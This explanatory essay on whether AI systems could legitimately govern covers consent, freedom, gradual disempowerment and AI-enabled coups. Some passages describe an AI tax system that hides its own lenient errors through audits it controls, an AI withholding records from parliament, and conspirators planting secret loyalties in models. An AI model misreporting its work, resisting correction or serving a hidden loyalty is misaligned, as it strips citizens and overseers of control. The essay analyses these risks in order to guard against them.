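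That conclusion needs a further condition, because the results of a form of government include what happens when it fails. Suppose an ordinary government produces 70 units of benefit every year and an algocrat produces 90, but each year there is a 1% chance that the algocrat fails and produces nothing. If nobody can remove it after a failure, its expected total over a century is about 5,650 units, compared with 7,000 for the ordinary government. If people can replace it with an equally good system after one bad year, the total rises to about 8,910. Someone who cares only about results should therefore consider how easily people could remove the algocrat, as well as how well it governs in a typical year.

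Others value democracy because equal political power treats people as equals. Lechterman doubts that this argument rules out the algocrat, which would not live among people as a superior class or demand privileges from them. He thinks the loss of self-government may be a better objection, since people might feel alienated from a society they had no part in making. But he is unsure how much weight this should have against a large reduction in injustice. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra's defence of technocracy leads him to a similar conclusion, that people who think human involvement in politics is important may need new and stronger defences of it.

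## Freedom, equality and consent under a benevolent AI ruler

Suppose an AI system governed a country better than any cabinet ever had, and continued to do so. People living there could still object that they were not free, that they had lost their standing as equals, or that their society was no longer their own work. None of these objections depends on the system making a bad decision, so good results do not answer them. A vote to install the system might not answer them either, because it is doubtful that a people can consent to such rule, especially on behalf of later generations.

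### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to a power that one cannot check, however kindly its holder uses it. The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes with her. She can do as she likes, but only while he allows it, so she has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A tax that citizens can contest and repeal therefore interferes with them without dominating them.

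Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to a superintelligent AI that cares about people:

1. People are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligent AI would have that power even if it never misused it.
3. So people living under it would be unfree.

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. An AI ruler might consult people before acting, but only because it wanted to, whereas citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them. Sparrow thinks the AI would have to be unable to harm anyone, not just unwilling, and that if its designers made its motives permanent, they would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

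The second premise is open to doubt because, for Pettit, only an agent can dominate. Economic pressures can limit a family's choices without dominating it. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems cannot dominate anyone because they have no will or intentions. They contrast such systems with a police officer who may search anyone who seems suspicious. Even if the officer means well, the person searched is subject to the officer's judgment. The outcome of an automated rule does not depend on anyone's mood or on how polite a person is. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who value non-domination should want machines to take over many decisions that officials now make at their discretion.

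One objection is that the machine carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that people are still better off under rules fixed in advance, because they can plan their lives around them. They add that a system need not serve its makers' private will if elected representatives install it, people can contest its decisions, and it relies only on reasons every citizen could accept. A bank's lending algorithm would not meet these conditions.

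This reply suits a program that applies published benefit rules much better than it suits an AI ruler. Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will" as remote from their concerns, but a system that chose a society's goals, made plans and revised them would be hard to set aside. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems already act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, whether or not they have minds. Employees can be at the mercy of a company even though it has no feelings. Similarly, an AI system might dominate people without having any welfare of its own if it can choose how to treat them and they cannot check its choices.

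Defenders of AI rule therefore face a dilemma. If the system sets its own goals, it is probably enough of an agent to dominate people, and if somebody else sets them, that person dominates everyone who has no say. For example, directors of an AI company who could retrain the ruler overnight would dominate the country's citizens even if they never did so. Citizens could avoid both outcomes by controlling the goals together, but then they would be governing with a machine's help rather than being ruled by it.

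*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God. So anyone persuaded by Sparrow should hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that people who find this conclusion unwelcome should stop assuming that we ought to want complete freedom.

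Luck then imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen. An AI that could step in would dominate humanity, but the future with that AI is clearly better. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children.

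The alien example justifies much less than AI rule. It supports a power to prevent atrocities, which is closer to a constitutional court's power than a government's, and it gives no reason to let an AI system set rents or school curricula. Parents also lose most of their power when their children grow up. Luck is not particularly confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

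### Equal subjection to a machine

The philosopher Niko Kolodny bases the case for democracy on how citizens stand towards one another:

1. People should be able to live together without some of them standing above others.
2. People who have more influence than others over common decisions stand above them.
3. So everyone should have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions.

An AI ruler seems to pass this test, because nobody would have any influence over its decisions and so everyone's influence would be equal. As Sparks and Jayaram explain, Kolodny allows for procedures that nobody can influence. In a lottery for military service, for example, nobody can affect the result, and nobody ranks above anyone else because of it. Kolodny also sees an advantage in inherited laws, because the people who made them are dead and we cannot be the social inferiors of people with whom we have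 no dealings. Sparks and Jayaram think we cannot be the social inferiors of machines either. A billionaire and a tenant would have the same say under an AI ruler, whereas in most democracies they do not, because rich donors find it easier to get a minister's attention.

Keeping people equal would be difficult in practice, because somebody has to maintain the computers, test the updates and decide what counts as a fault. If 200 engineers could shift the system's priorities, they would be a ruling class even if none of them held office. Equal subjection to the AI therefore satisfies Kolodny's argument only if nobody has more influence over the system than anyone else.

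The machine itself must also have no social standing. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for non-domination, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Citizens under an AI ruler might pass this test with each other but fail it with the machine. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence much as dogs and cats try to please their owners. If people thanked the machine, pleaded with it and feared displeasing it, it would be hard to claim that nobody had a superior.

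Sparks and Jayaram admit that even well-designed automation may take away people's ability to judge those who judge them. Human officials feel it when we blame or resent them. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. A tenant can complain that an automated decision is wrong, but it makes little sense for her to resent the software. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a marriage in which the partners share every decision fairly but neither is open to the other's anger or hurt. They are not sure that a society needs this kind of relationship, since citizens are not spouses. People also have nobody to blame when a clerk follows rules that leave no room for judgment, and few would say that this ends equality. The loss would be much greater if no human official anywhere had made the decision or could change it.

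### Authorship and dignity

Even if nobody stood above anyone else, people might feel that they no longer ran their own society. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, explores this with Landru, an imaginary AI named after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Politicians begin by adopting Landru's proposals because they are better than their own. Later one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy. It follows public opinion closely, gives everyone's views equal weight and can change a policy at any time without waiting for an election. Slater's argument against it runs as follows:

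1. A people is autonomous only if it authorises the important decisions about how it lives.
2. Authorising them takes a regular say and some understanding of the reasons for them.
3. Under Landru, the people have neither.
4. So they are not autonomous, even if Landru adopts exactly the policies they would have chosen.

Slater compares this to an assistant who orders new office furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she was about to order the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he would not have wronged her, but she still would not have made the decision herself.

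Voters directly authorise few decisions now, which is a difficulty for Slater. Nobody in Britain voted on freezing the housing allowance, for example. Slater counts electing representatives as a form of authorisation, so an opponent can ask why electing Landru would not count too. It might, if people voted often enough and understood what they were voting for. Slater would accept laws written by AI if the public had a say on them and the system could explain its reasons to at least some people, who could then explain them to others. Ireland did something similar with a citizens' assembly, whose work led to the 2018 referendum on abortion. Slater's argument therefore rules out a single vote after which the public has no further say, but it allows AI systems to draft laws.

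A second weakness is that a nation is not much like an employer. Slater assumes that what makes a person autonomous also makes a group autonomous, but one voter among 30 million has little influence on the result, and those on the losing side did not choose it. The argument will be much more persuasive to people who see their country's decisions as partly their own than to people who never have.

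Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is concerned with dignity. Her main examples are a defendant facing life in prison and a patient whose insurer will not pay for life-saving treatment:

1. When a decision will change someone's life, respect for that person requires a human being who understands the stakes to take responsibility for it.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility in this way.
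3. So leaving such decisions to AI degrades the people they affect, even if every decision is correct.

One reply is that a machine that treated everyone alike would be treating them as equals. Susienka answers that equal treatment is not recognition, because nobody would have faced the defendant and considered what the sentence would do to his life. Another reply is that a judge could review and overrule the machine's decision. Susienka doubts that judges would often do this, because they would feel pressure to conform, and the experiments on human oversight give some support to her view.

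Susienka objects that AI assesses people using statistics about others like them, such as their neighbours. This objection is weaker against today's systems, which can read a defendant's entire file when an overworked judge may not have time to. Many defendants would prefer a correct acquittal by a machine to a wrongful conviction by a judge who agonised over it. Dignity must therefore be weighed against accuracy, and Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, which she wants the public to define. Her argument is more convincing for a prison sentence than for a housing allowance, because the minister who sets the allowance never meets most tenants.

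Susienka also thinks that people degrade themselves by giving such decisions away. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in 1861 about an all-wise despot of "superhuman mental activity" ruling a passive people. He expected that people who decided nothing important would lose the ability to decide and much of their interest in one another's welfare. Mill's prediction could be wrong, since people freed from politics might put their energy into science, their families or a local choir.

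### Voting to give up self-government

Defenders of AI rule can reply that adults are entitled to trade some freedom for safety and comfort. Mill gave the best-known argument for a limit on such trades in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should normally respect people's choices about their own lives, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", because the reason for respecting his choice is his liberty, and this choice would end it.

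Mill's argument allows some irreversible choices, such as having a child or donating a kidney, because they leave most later decisions open. A permanent handover is more like slavery because it would cover every later collective decision. Unlike slaves, people could keep their private freedoms, but only as long as the ruler allowed it.

Democracies do limit their own future choices. They are traditionally compared to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Governments have a similar reason to give up control of interest rates, which they might otherwise cut before an election. People can later undo these arrangements, which they could not do after a permanent handover of power to an AI.

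| Arrangement | What elected politicians give up | How the people can get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Bank of England | Control of interest rates | An ordinary Act of Parliament |
| US Constitution | The power to change basic rules by simple majority | An amendment, usually with two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states |
| Five-year AI mandate | Control of policy for five years | Voting against renewal |
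| Permanent AI mandate | All control of policy | No lawful way |

Ulysses also told his sailors to untie him once the danger had passed. Some constitutions do contain permanent limits, but these often protect self-government. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, so parliament could not lawfully amend it to install a permanent AI ruler, however large the majority.

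People who voted against a permanent AI ruler would have a separate complaint. Suppose a country approves one by 52% to 48%. The losing side in an ordinary election can try again in a few years, but here the majority has given away the minority's future votes as well as its own. People may be entitled to give up their own right to vote, but it does not follow that they can give up other people's.

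Even a unanimous vote would not fairly bind people born later. After sixty years, someone who voted at 18 would be 78, and almost everyone younger would have had no part in the choice. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, such as the independence their parents had borrowed money to win, and that regular expiry would make government unstable. He thought that people tacitly consent to laws they leave unchallenged. Tacit consent is a reasonable defence of an old constitution, but not of a permanent AI ruler, because silence is not a sign of consent when people have no way to object.

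A renewable mandate avoids much of this. The losing side gets another chance, young people get a vote when they grow up, and the prospect of losing the mandate puts some check on whoever controls the system. The length of the term matters because a vote every fifty years, which Slater considers, would give many people only one chance to vote in their adult lives. It is also safer for the mandate to lapse unless voters renew it than to continue until they revoke it, because if it lapses, the public gets its power back even when voters are indifferent or divided.

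An expiry date alone does not ensure that a ruler governs by consent. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. The parliament that extended the Act in 1937 and 1939 contained only Nazis and their allies, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by decree. A renewal vote gives real consent only if voters can hear criticism that the ruler does not control, they have another government to choose, and the ruler would leave if it lost.

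### What people say they would accept

Whether people would vote for an AI ruler is separate from whether they could rightly do so, and survey answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2019 survey commissioned by a research centre at IE University in Spain, 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, which produced the 51% figure, instead asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI, so some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians. In a 2023 German survey, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions.

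Experiments allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can keep the decision the same and change only who made it. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) built on an experiment that Starke and Lünich ran in April 2019. They showed 572 members of a German volunteer panel the same division of the EU budget. One group read that politicians had decided it, another that an AI system had, and a third that politicians had passed an AI system's proposal.

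On a five-point scale, respondents gave the politicians only 1.9 for letting citizens take part, and they rated the AI system about half a point lower. They also rated the AI's procedure and budget about a third of a point lower, although the budget was identical. When politicians passed the AI's proposal, respondents thought citizens had less say than under politicians alone, but they found the procedure and budget just as acceptable. The panel was not representative of Germans, and nearly 60% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification.

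The follow-up study asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Respondents again thought that citizens had slightly more say when humans decided alone than when AI assisted, and the researchers again found no difference in how respondents rated the procedure or the result. Describing energy supply as a security threat did not make people significantly more favourable to AI. The study did not include an AI system that decided alone. It was submitted in January 2024, so its respondents had not seen what today's AI systems can do.

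A newer American experiment looked at "losers' consent", the willingness of the losing side to accept a decision as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 online workers to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants' predicted views and could listen to them describe their experiences. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

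Seeing the chart raised people's trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations and their sense of understanding the decisions by 0.77, both large effects. It barely changed their views on the policies. The effect on trust was only about 0.18 among people who had also done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The interview did make people feel more heard. The study tested AI as an aid to voting, so it does not show how people would react to losing under an AI ruler.

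However, the study also illustrates why acceptance is not legitimacy. The decisions were simulated, and the researchers selected the profiles in each chart so that the crowd seemed to disagree with the participant, which was reasonable because they wanted to study people who had lost. Participants came to trust the outcome more even though their votes had no effect on it. An AI ruler that controlled what people saw of one another's opinions could raise its approval in the same way without giving anyone more say.

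## Whether a power once handed over can be taken back

A renewable mandate gives voters the legal right to take power back from an AI system, but they may still be unable to do it. Taking it back requires that someone notice a problem, that enough people agree about it, that other people be able to take over the work, and that those who want the power back have enough force or money on their side.

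Britain's departure from the European Union is a fairly successful case of taking powers back. Britain had a legal right to leave, and nobody tried to stop it by force after the 2016 referendum. But the EU had negotiated Britain's trade deals since 1973, so the government had very few trade negotiators and hired a former New Zealand trade ambassador to lead them. It could hire from abroad because other countries still had people with the skill. If every country had left trade negotiations to AI for decades, there would have been nobody to hire.

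### A tax authority after twenty years

Suppose a country hands its tax authority to an AI system, under a law that lets parliament end the arrangement by a simple majority. The system assesses every tax return, chooses whom to investigate and collects the money. After twenty years the authority's staff has fallen from 60,000 to 3,000, and only 500 have ever assessed a tax return.

Parliament might not notice a problem because it gets its figures from the system. Tax authorities estimate unpaid tax partly by auditing random taxpayers, and here the system carries out those audits too. If it slowly became too lenient with companies that move profits between countries, its audits would miss the same money as its assessments, and the official estimate of unpaid tax would stay low.

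If a few economists noticed a fault, they would still have to persuade others. The companies that benefit would dispute the economists' figures, while most households would see only that their refunds arrive on time. An MP who suspected a fault might keep quiet, because whoever ended the arrangement would get the blame for the first late refunds.

The country would then need people who could do the work. Suppose training an inspector takes three years and each experienced inspector can train four others at a time. The 500 inspectors would become 2,500 after three years, 12,500 after six and 62,500 after nine, if nobody retired. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that replacing staff with AI saves money at once but removes the junior posts in which people become experts. The government could switch to another AI system much sooner, but it would need people who understood tax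 well enough to judge whether the new system was better.

Regular practice would help officials keep the skills they need to take a power back. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A tax authority could keep a few thousand inspectors who assess a random sample of returns by hand every year, which would also give parliament an independent check on the AI system.

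Finally, the government would need tax revenue to pay the new inspectors, and whoever controls the tax system could slow collection or withhold the records of who owes what. A cooperative AI system would hand over its records and even train its replacements, but people would most want to take power back from one that did not cooperate.

If each of the four requirements had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, parliament would succeed only 41% of the time. In reality, the requirements affect one another. A sudden collapse in revenue would alert everyone and end most of the disagreement, but it would also leave the government with less money. A slow decline is more dangerous because the experienced staff may all have retired before anyone agrees there is a problem.

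Dependence alone does not make a loss of power permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The country in the example depends heavily on its system, but it could recover in about ten years if it were able to borrow enough to pay its police and nurses in the meantime.

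### Why states have needed their people

That country could recover because people still ran the rest of the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if AI replaced people almost everywhere. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. States have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
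2. AI could do most of this work, so states would need people much less.
3. Voting and other formal controls would then lose much of their backing.
4. Competition would push states and companies to replace people anyway, and people who lost influence in one part of society would find it harder to defend elsewhere.
5. So people could permanently lose influence over their societies, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

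Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise by drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and those that needed large armies had reason to extend political rights. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

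The third premise is about what happens when a government ignores its voters. Today workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to clear the streets. Governments know this, so they rarely provoke such resistance. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, a government that cancelled an election would risk much less. Kulveit and colleagues think it more likely that elections would continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI to advise them, write their laws and interpret existing ones.

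The fourth premise explains why people might not stop this even if they saw it coming. A country that kept human officers and officials might fall behind a rival that didn't. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of the profit to lobby against restrictions. Redistribution would not fully solve the problem, because if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

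The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe differs from most accounts of AI taking power because every system might do exactly what its owner asked. A company's AI would cut the company's costs, and an army's AI would make the army stronger. They therefore doubt that aligning individual systems would be enough, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing that outcome.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

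Suppose a state now collects 100 units of revenue a year, mostly from workers' wages and spending, and in twenty years collects 200 a year, mostly from AI firms.

| Source of revenue | Now | In twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and workers' spending | 70 | 20 |
| AI firms | 10 | 150 |
| Everything else | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Suppose a government is considering a law that would let AI firms build data centres without consulting residents. The law would provoke strikes that cut revenue from wages and workers' spending by 10%, but it would raise revenue from AI firms by 5%. It would cost the state 6.5 units of revenue now, but in twenty years, when AI firms supplied a much larger share of revenue, it would bring in an extra 5.5. Residents would be just as angry then and have just as many votes, but the finance ministry would support the law instead of opposing it.

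AI firms would also gain power over the state because they could threaten to move abroad. The state would lose about 3% of its income if firms paying a third of its AI revenue left now, and about 25% if they left in twenty years.

People in this state might be richer than before, because the government has twice as much to spend. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but steadily lose influence. In the "absolute" form, they would struggle to get even food and land because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

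*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models, based on how much text the models process. It argues that governments should introduce the tax soon, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax could pay for people's incomes, but it would not make the state need citizens again, because the money would still come from AI.

### Whether oil revenue weakens democracy

Oil states are the nearest historical test, because a government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing its people much. Political scientists call these "rentier states". Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that early writers on rentier states reversed an American revolutionary slogan to "no representation without taxation". In 2001 Michael Ross published an influential statistical study that linked oil wealth to less democracy.

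Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. Because oil states might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, summarise the results for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no "resource curse".

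Andersen and Ross replied that the oil states had become slightly more democratic while countries without oil had become much more so, a difference that a study of oil states alone could not reveal. They also argued that the effect began only when governments took control of the profits. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until many were nationalised in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

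Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate the yearly chance of a transition to democracy. They counted a country as an oil producer if its oil was worth more than $100 per person a year.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over those 22 years, and an oil producer would have had a 29% chance. The gap was wider for countries whose oil was worth more than $500 per person, which had only a 0.74% chance each year.

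These are simple comparisons, and the effect looks smaller in statistical models that take other differences into account. In one model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. The fall was 4.7 points when Andersen and Ross assumed that the effect of oil had changed in 1984 instead of 1980, and nobody can fix the date of that change precisely.

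*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed the wider research four years after Haber and Menaldo's challenge. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. But most of the evidence was for oil keeping dictatorships in power. Results for existing democracies were mixed, and some studies found that oil made them more stable.

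Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They argue that any oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some newer democracies elsewhere to survive. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democratic around 2000.

Ross describes an experiment that tested the role of taxation more directly. Of 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, some experienced a simulated tax and others a windfall. The tax led villagers to monitor their officials more, but the windfall did not. This suggests that citizens who stop paying tax may monitor their government less, as well as having less power over it.

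The oil evidence gives moderate support to the idea that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power, but much weaker support to the idea that it would undo an established democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, oil revenue only makes a government less dependent on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state that could replace them with AI as well might be freer to ignore its people than any oil state has been.

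The nationalisations of the 1970s also suggest that it matters who keeps the profits from AI. If AI companies paid little tax, as the oil companies once did in many countries, governments would not become rentier states. Citizens might then have to worry more about the companies' power than the state's.

The oil states Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. *Position* is wrong to claim that most of these citizens live in abject poverty. Their situation is closer to the comfortable loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

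### Objections to gradual disempowerment and recent work on it

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that votes need economic backing. Most no longer work and few could fight, but democratic governments treat them generously because so many of them vote. A defender of the claim can reply that pensioners have allies, since workers and soldiers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody had an economic role, voters would have no such allies.

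History also shows that states can depend on people's labour without giving them any rights, as slave-owning states did. People gained influence from their work mainly when they could withhold it, by striking, leaving or refusing to enlist. This weakens the first premise but does not refute it, because AI would also take away the power to withhold work.

Others doubt that ordinary people have much influence to lose. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of those questions, so middle-income Americans often got what they wanted anyway. If Gilens and Page are right, being needed as workers has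 protected people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This assumption is questionable because people who lose their jobs will still have votes for some time and could vote to restrict AI. But they would have to do so before companies turned their profits into political power and before the state came to rely on those companies' taxes.

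AI might help people to act in time. If everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, the advisers could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would make the problem easier to notice and agree on. It would do less to supply trained people or to give bargaining power to a population that no longer worked.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage to the argument, in which workers compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win business because they are more efficient, and the people in them let AI shape their values and judgments, much important work could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be doing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which governments delegate more because people are slower than AI,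 people lose their skills, and resistance becomes harder. CBS News covered the risk for a general audience in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Coups that need only a few people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seek power, but AI could also help people who do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that a few people who commanded AI officials and soldiers could seize a state without anyone else's cooperation. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. An employee of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty before an army bought them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack other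 people's weapons.

Conspiracies usually become riskier as they grow. Suppose a coup needs the active help of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real plotters choose people they trust, and soldiers often wait to see what others will do, so large coups succeed more often than this suggests. Still, plotters would gain a great deal from needing fewer people.

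A coup of this kind would be difficult today because people still make up nearly all of every army and police force. AI models can plan operations and break into computers, but they cannot yet occupy a parliament. The risk will grow as governments buy more autonomous weapons and let AI run more of their offices. It will also depend heavily on who can give those systems orders.

### The official's power to refuse

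Officials and soldiers have stopped coups by refusing to take part. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Many civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up within five days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which still voted against the decree within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

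Refusal works because a leader's order passes through many people before it takes effect. Any of them can ask for it in writing, delay it, leak it or resign, and a leader cannot quickly replace thousands of trained people. A leader who expects refusals may never give the order. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls such restraints "implicit guardrails" and argues that automation would remove them unless governments deliberately replaced them. These guardrails also support the rivalries between branches of government that Madison relied on, because a court's ruling has little effect if nobody will carry it out.

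The power to refuse orders can also harm democracy. When Kapp's troops marched on Berlin, the army's leaders refused to fight them, and the elected government had to flee. In the 1950s, many officials in the American South resisted court orders to desegregate schools. The power to refuse is therefore most valuable when those who hold it are loyal to the constitution rather than to a party or a general.

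One way to preserve the ability to take a power back is to keep people in posts that control force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control helped to prevent nuclear war and asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, although his computers rated it as highly reliable. The paper suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. This could suit both sides, because a rival's human officers may be slower than software but can recognise a false alarm. Compliance would be hard to verify, since software can look the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve its decisions.

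Developers could also train AI systems to refuse. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break the law. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to see themselves as some of the "many hands" that seizing power has traditionally required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. If this training worked, it could be more reliable than human conscience because it would apply to every copy of the model. But if someone retrained the model or found a way around its training, every copy would obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders check models for secret loyalties and that governments buy from several developers.

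Fisher would give legislatures and courts their own AI systems so they could keep up with an executive that used AI. A parliamentary committee could then examine every order a minister gave to the army's systems instead of a small sample. This would help people notice an abuse, but the committee would still need somebody to act on what it found.

An AI system's ability to refuse orders could conflict with people's ability to take power back from it. An AI that administers taxes and may reject improper orders might also reject parliament's order to hand over its records. The usual answer is to let the system decline to act but never resist being corrected, replaced or switched off. In a coup, AI soldiers built this way would refuse to take part, and the plotters would have to find human soldiers, who could also refuse.

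Even then, a president whose AI soldiers refused to march could order engineers to replace them with a more obedient version. The president might be able to install the new model in an afternoon, whereas Kapp could not replace the central bank's staff in five days. A law could require the consent of the legislature or a court before anyone changed the systems that control force. The law would work only if the engineers, or whoever guarded the computers, refused to make the change without that consent.

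## A society administered by AI

In an AI-administered society, AI systems make and carry out most collective decisions. How easily people could take power back would depend on the society's design. Proposals range from AI ministers whom an elected parliament could dismiss to a single AI whose authority no parliament could revoke.

Suppose an AI system underestimates rents in seaside towns because it relies on cheap winter lets, so tenants there receive £20 a week too little in housing allowance.

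### AI ministers and personal delegates

The most familiar design keeps an elected parliament but replaces ministers with AI systems. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member, though that cabinet does not answer to an elected parliament. Under this design, parliament would set each AI minister's aims in a statute and could change them by an ordinary majority. For example, a statute could require the housing system to set benefits high enough to cover three in ten local rents. Tenants who were underpaid would complain to their MPs, who could question the officials supervising the system, order that the system use better figures, and vote to pay the tenants what they were owed.

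The main weakness is the volume of decisions. If AI ministers made 100,000 policy choices a year, each of Britain's 650 MPs would have to examine about 150 of them, or roughly one every sitting day. MPs would probably delegate this work to AI systems, and parliament's independence would then depend on whose systems they used.

A second design gives every citizen a personal AI delegate that votes on laws, as in Hidalgo's proposal for bots that negotiate with one another. Citizens set their own delegate's aims and can correct it or vote in person instead. After the mistake about rents, a seaside tenant could tell her delegate to vote for a higher allowance, but the increase would pass only if a majority of the other delegates also voted for it, and they would be using the same faulty figures.

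Mistakes that delegates share are much more dangerous than mistakes they make separately. Suppose 51% of 30 million citizens support a law. If each delegate has a 10% chance of misreading its citizen, the errors in the two directions largely cancel out, and the law still passes with about 50.8%. But if a shared bias turns 3% of the supporters' votes into votes against, support falls to 49.5% and the law fails. The company that trained the delegates could therefore decide close votes, even by accident.

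Delegated voting also makes it harder to keep ballots secret. A citizen can correct her delegate only if she can see how it voted. But if she can also show that record to others, an employer or a violent husband could demand to see it, and the secret ballot is meant to prevent such pressure.

### AIs that check one another

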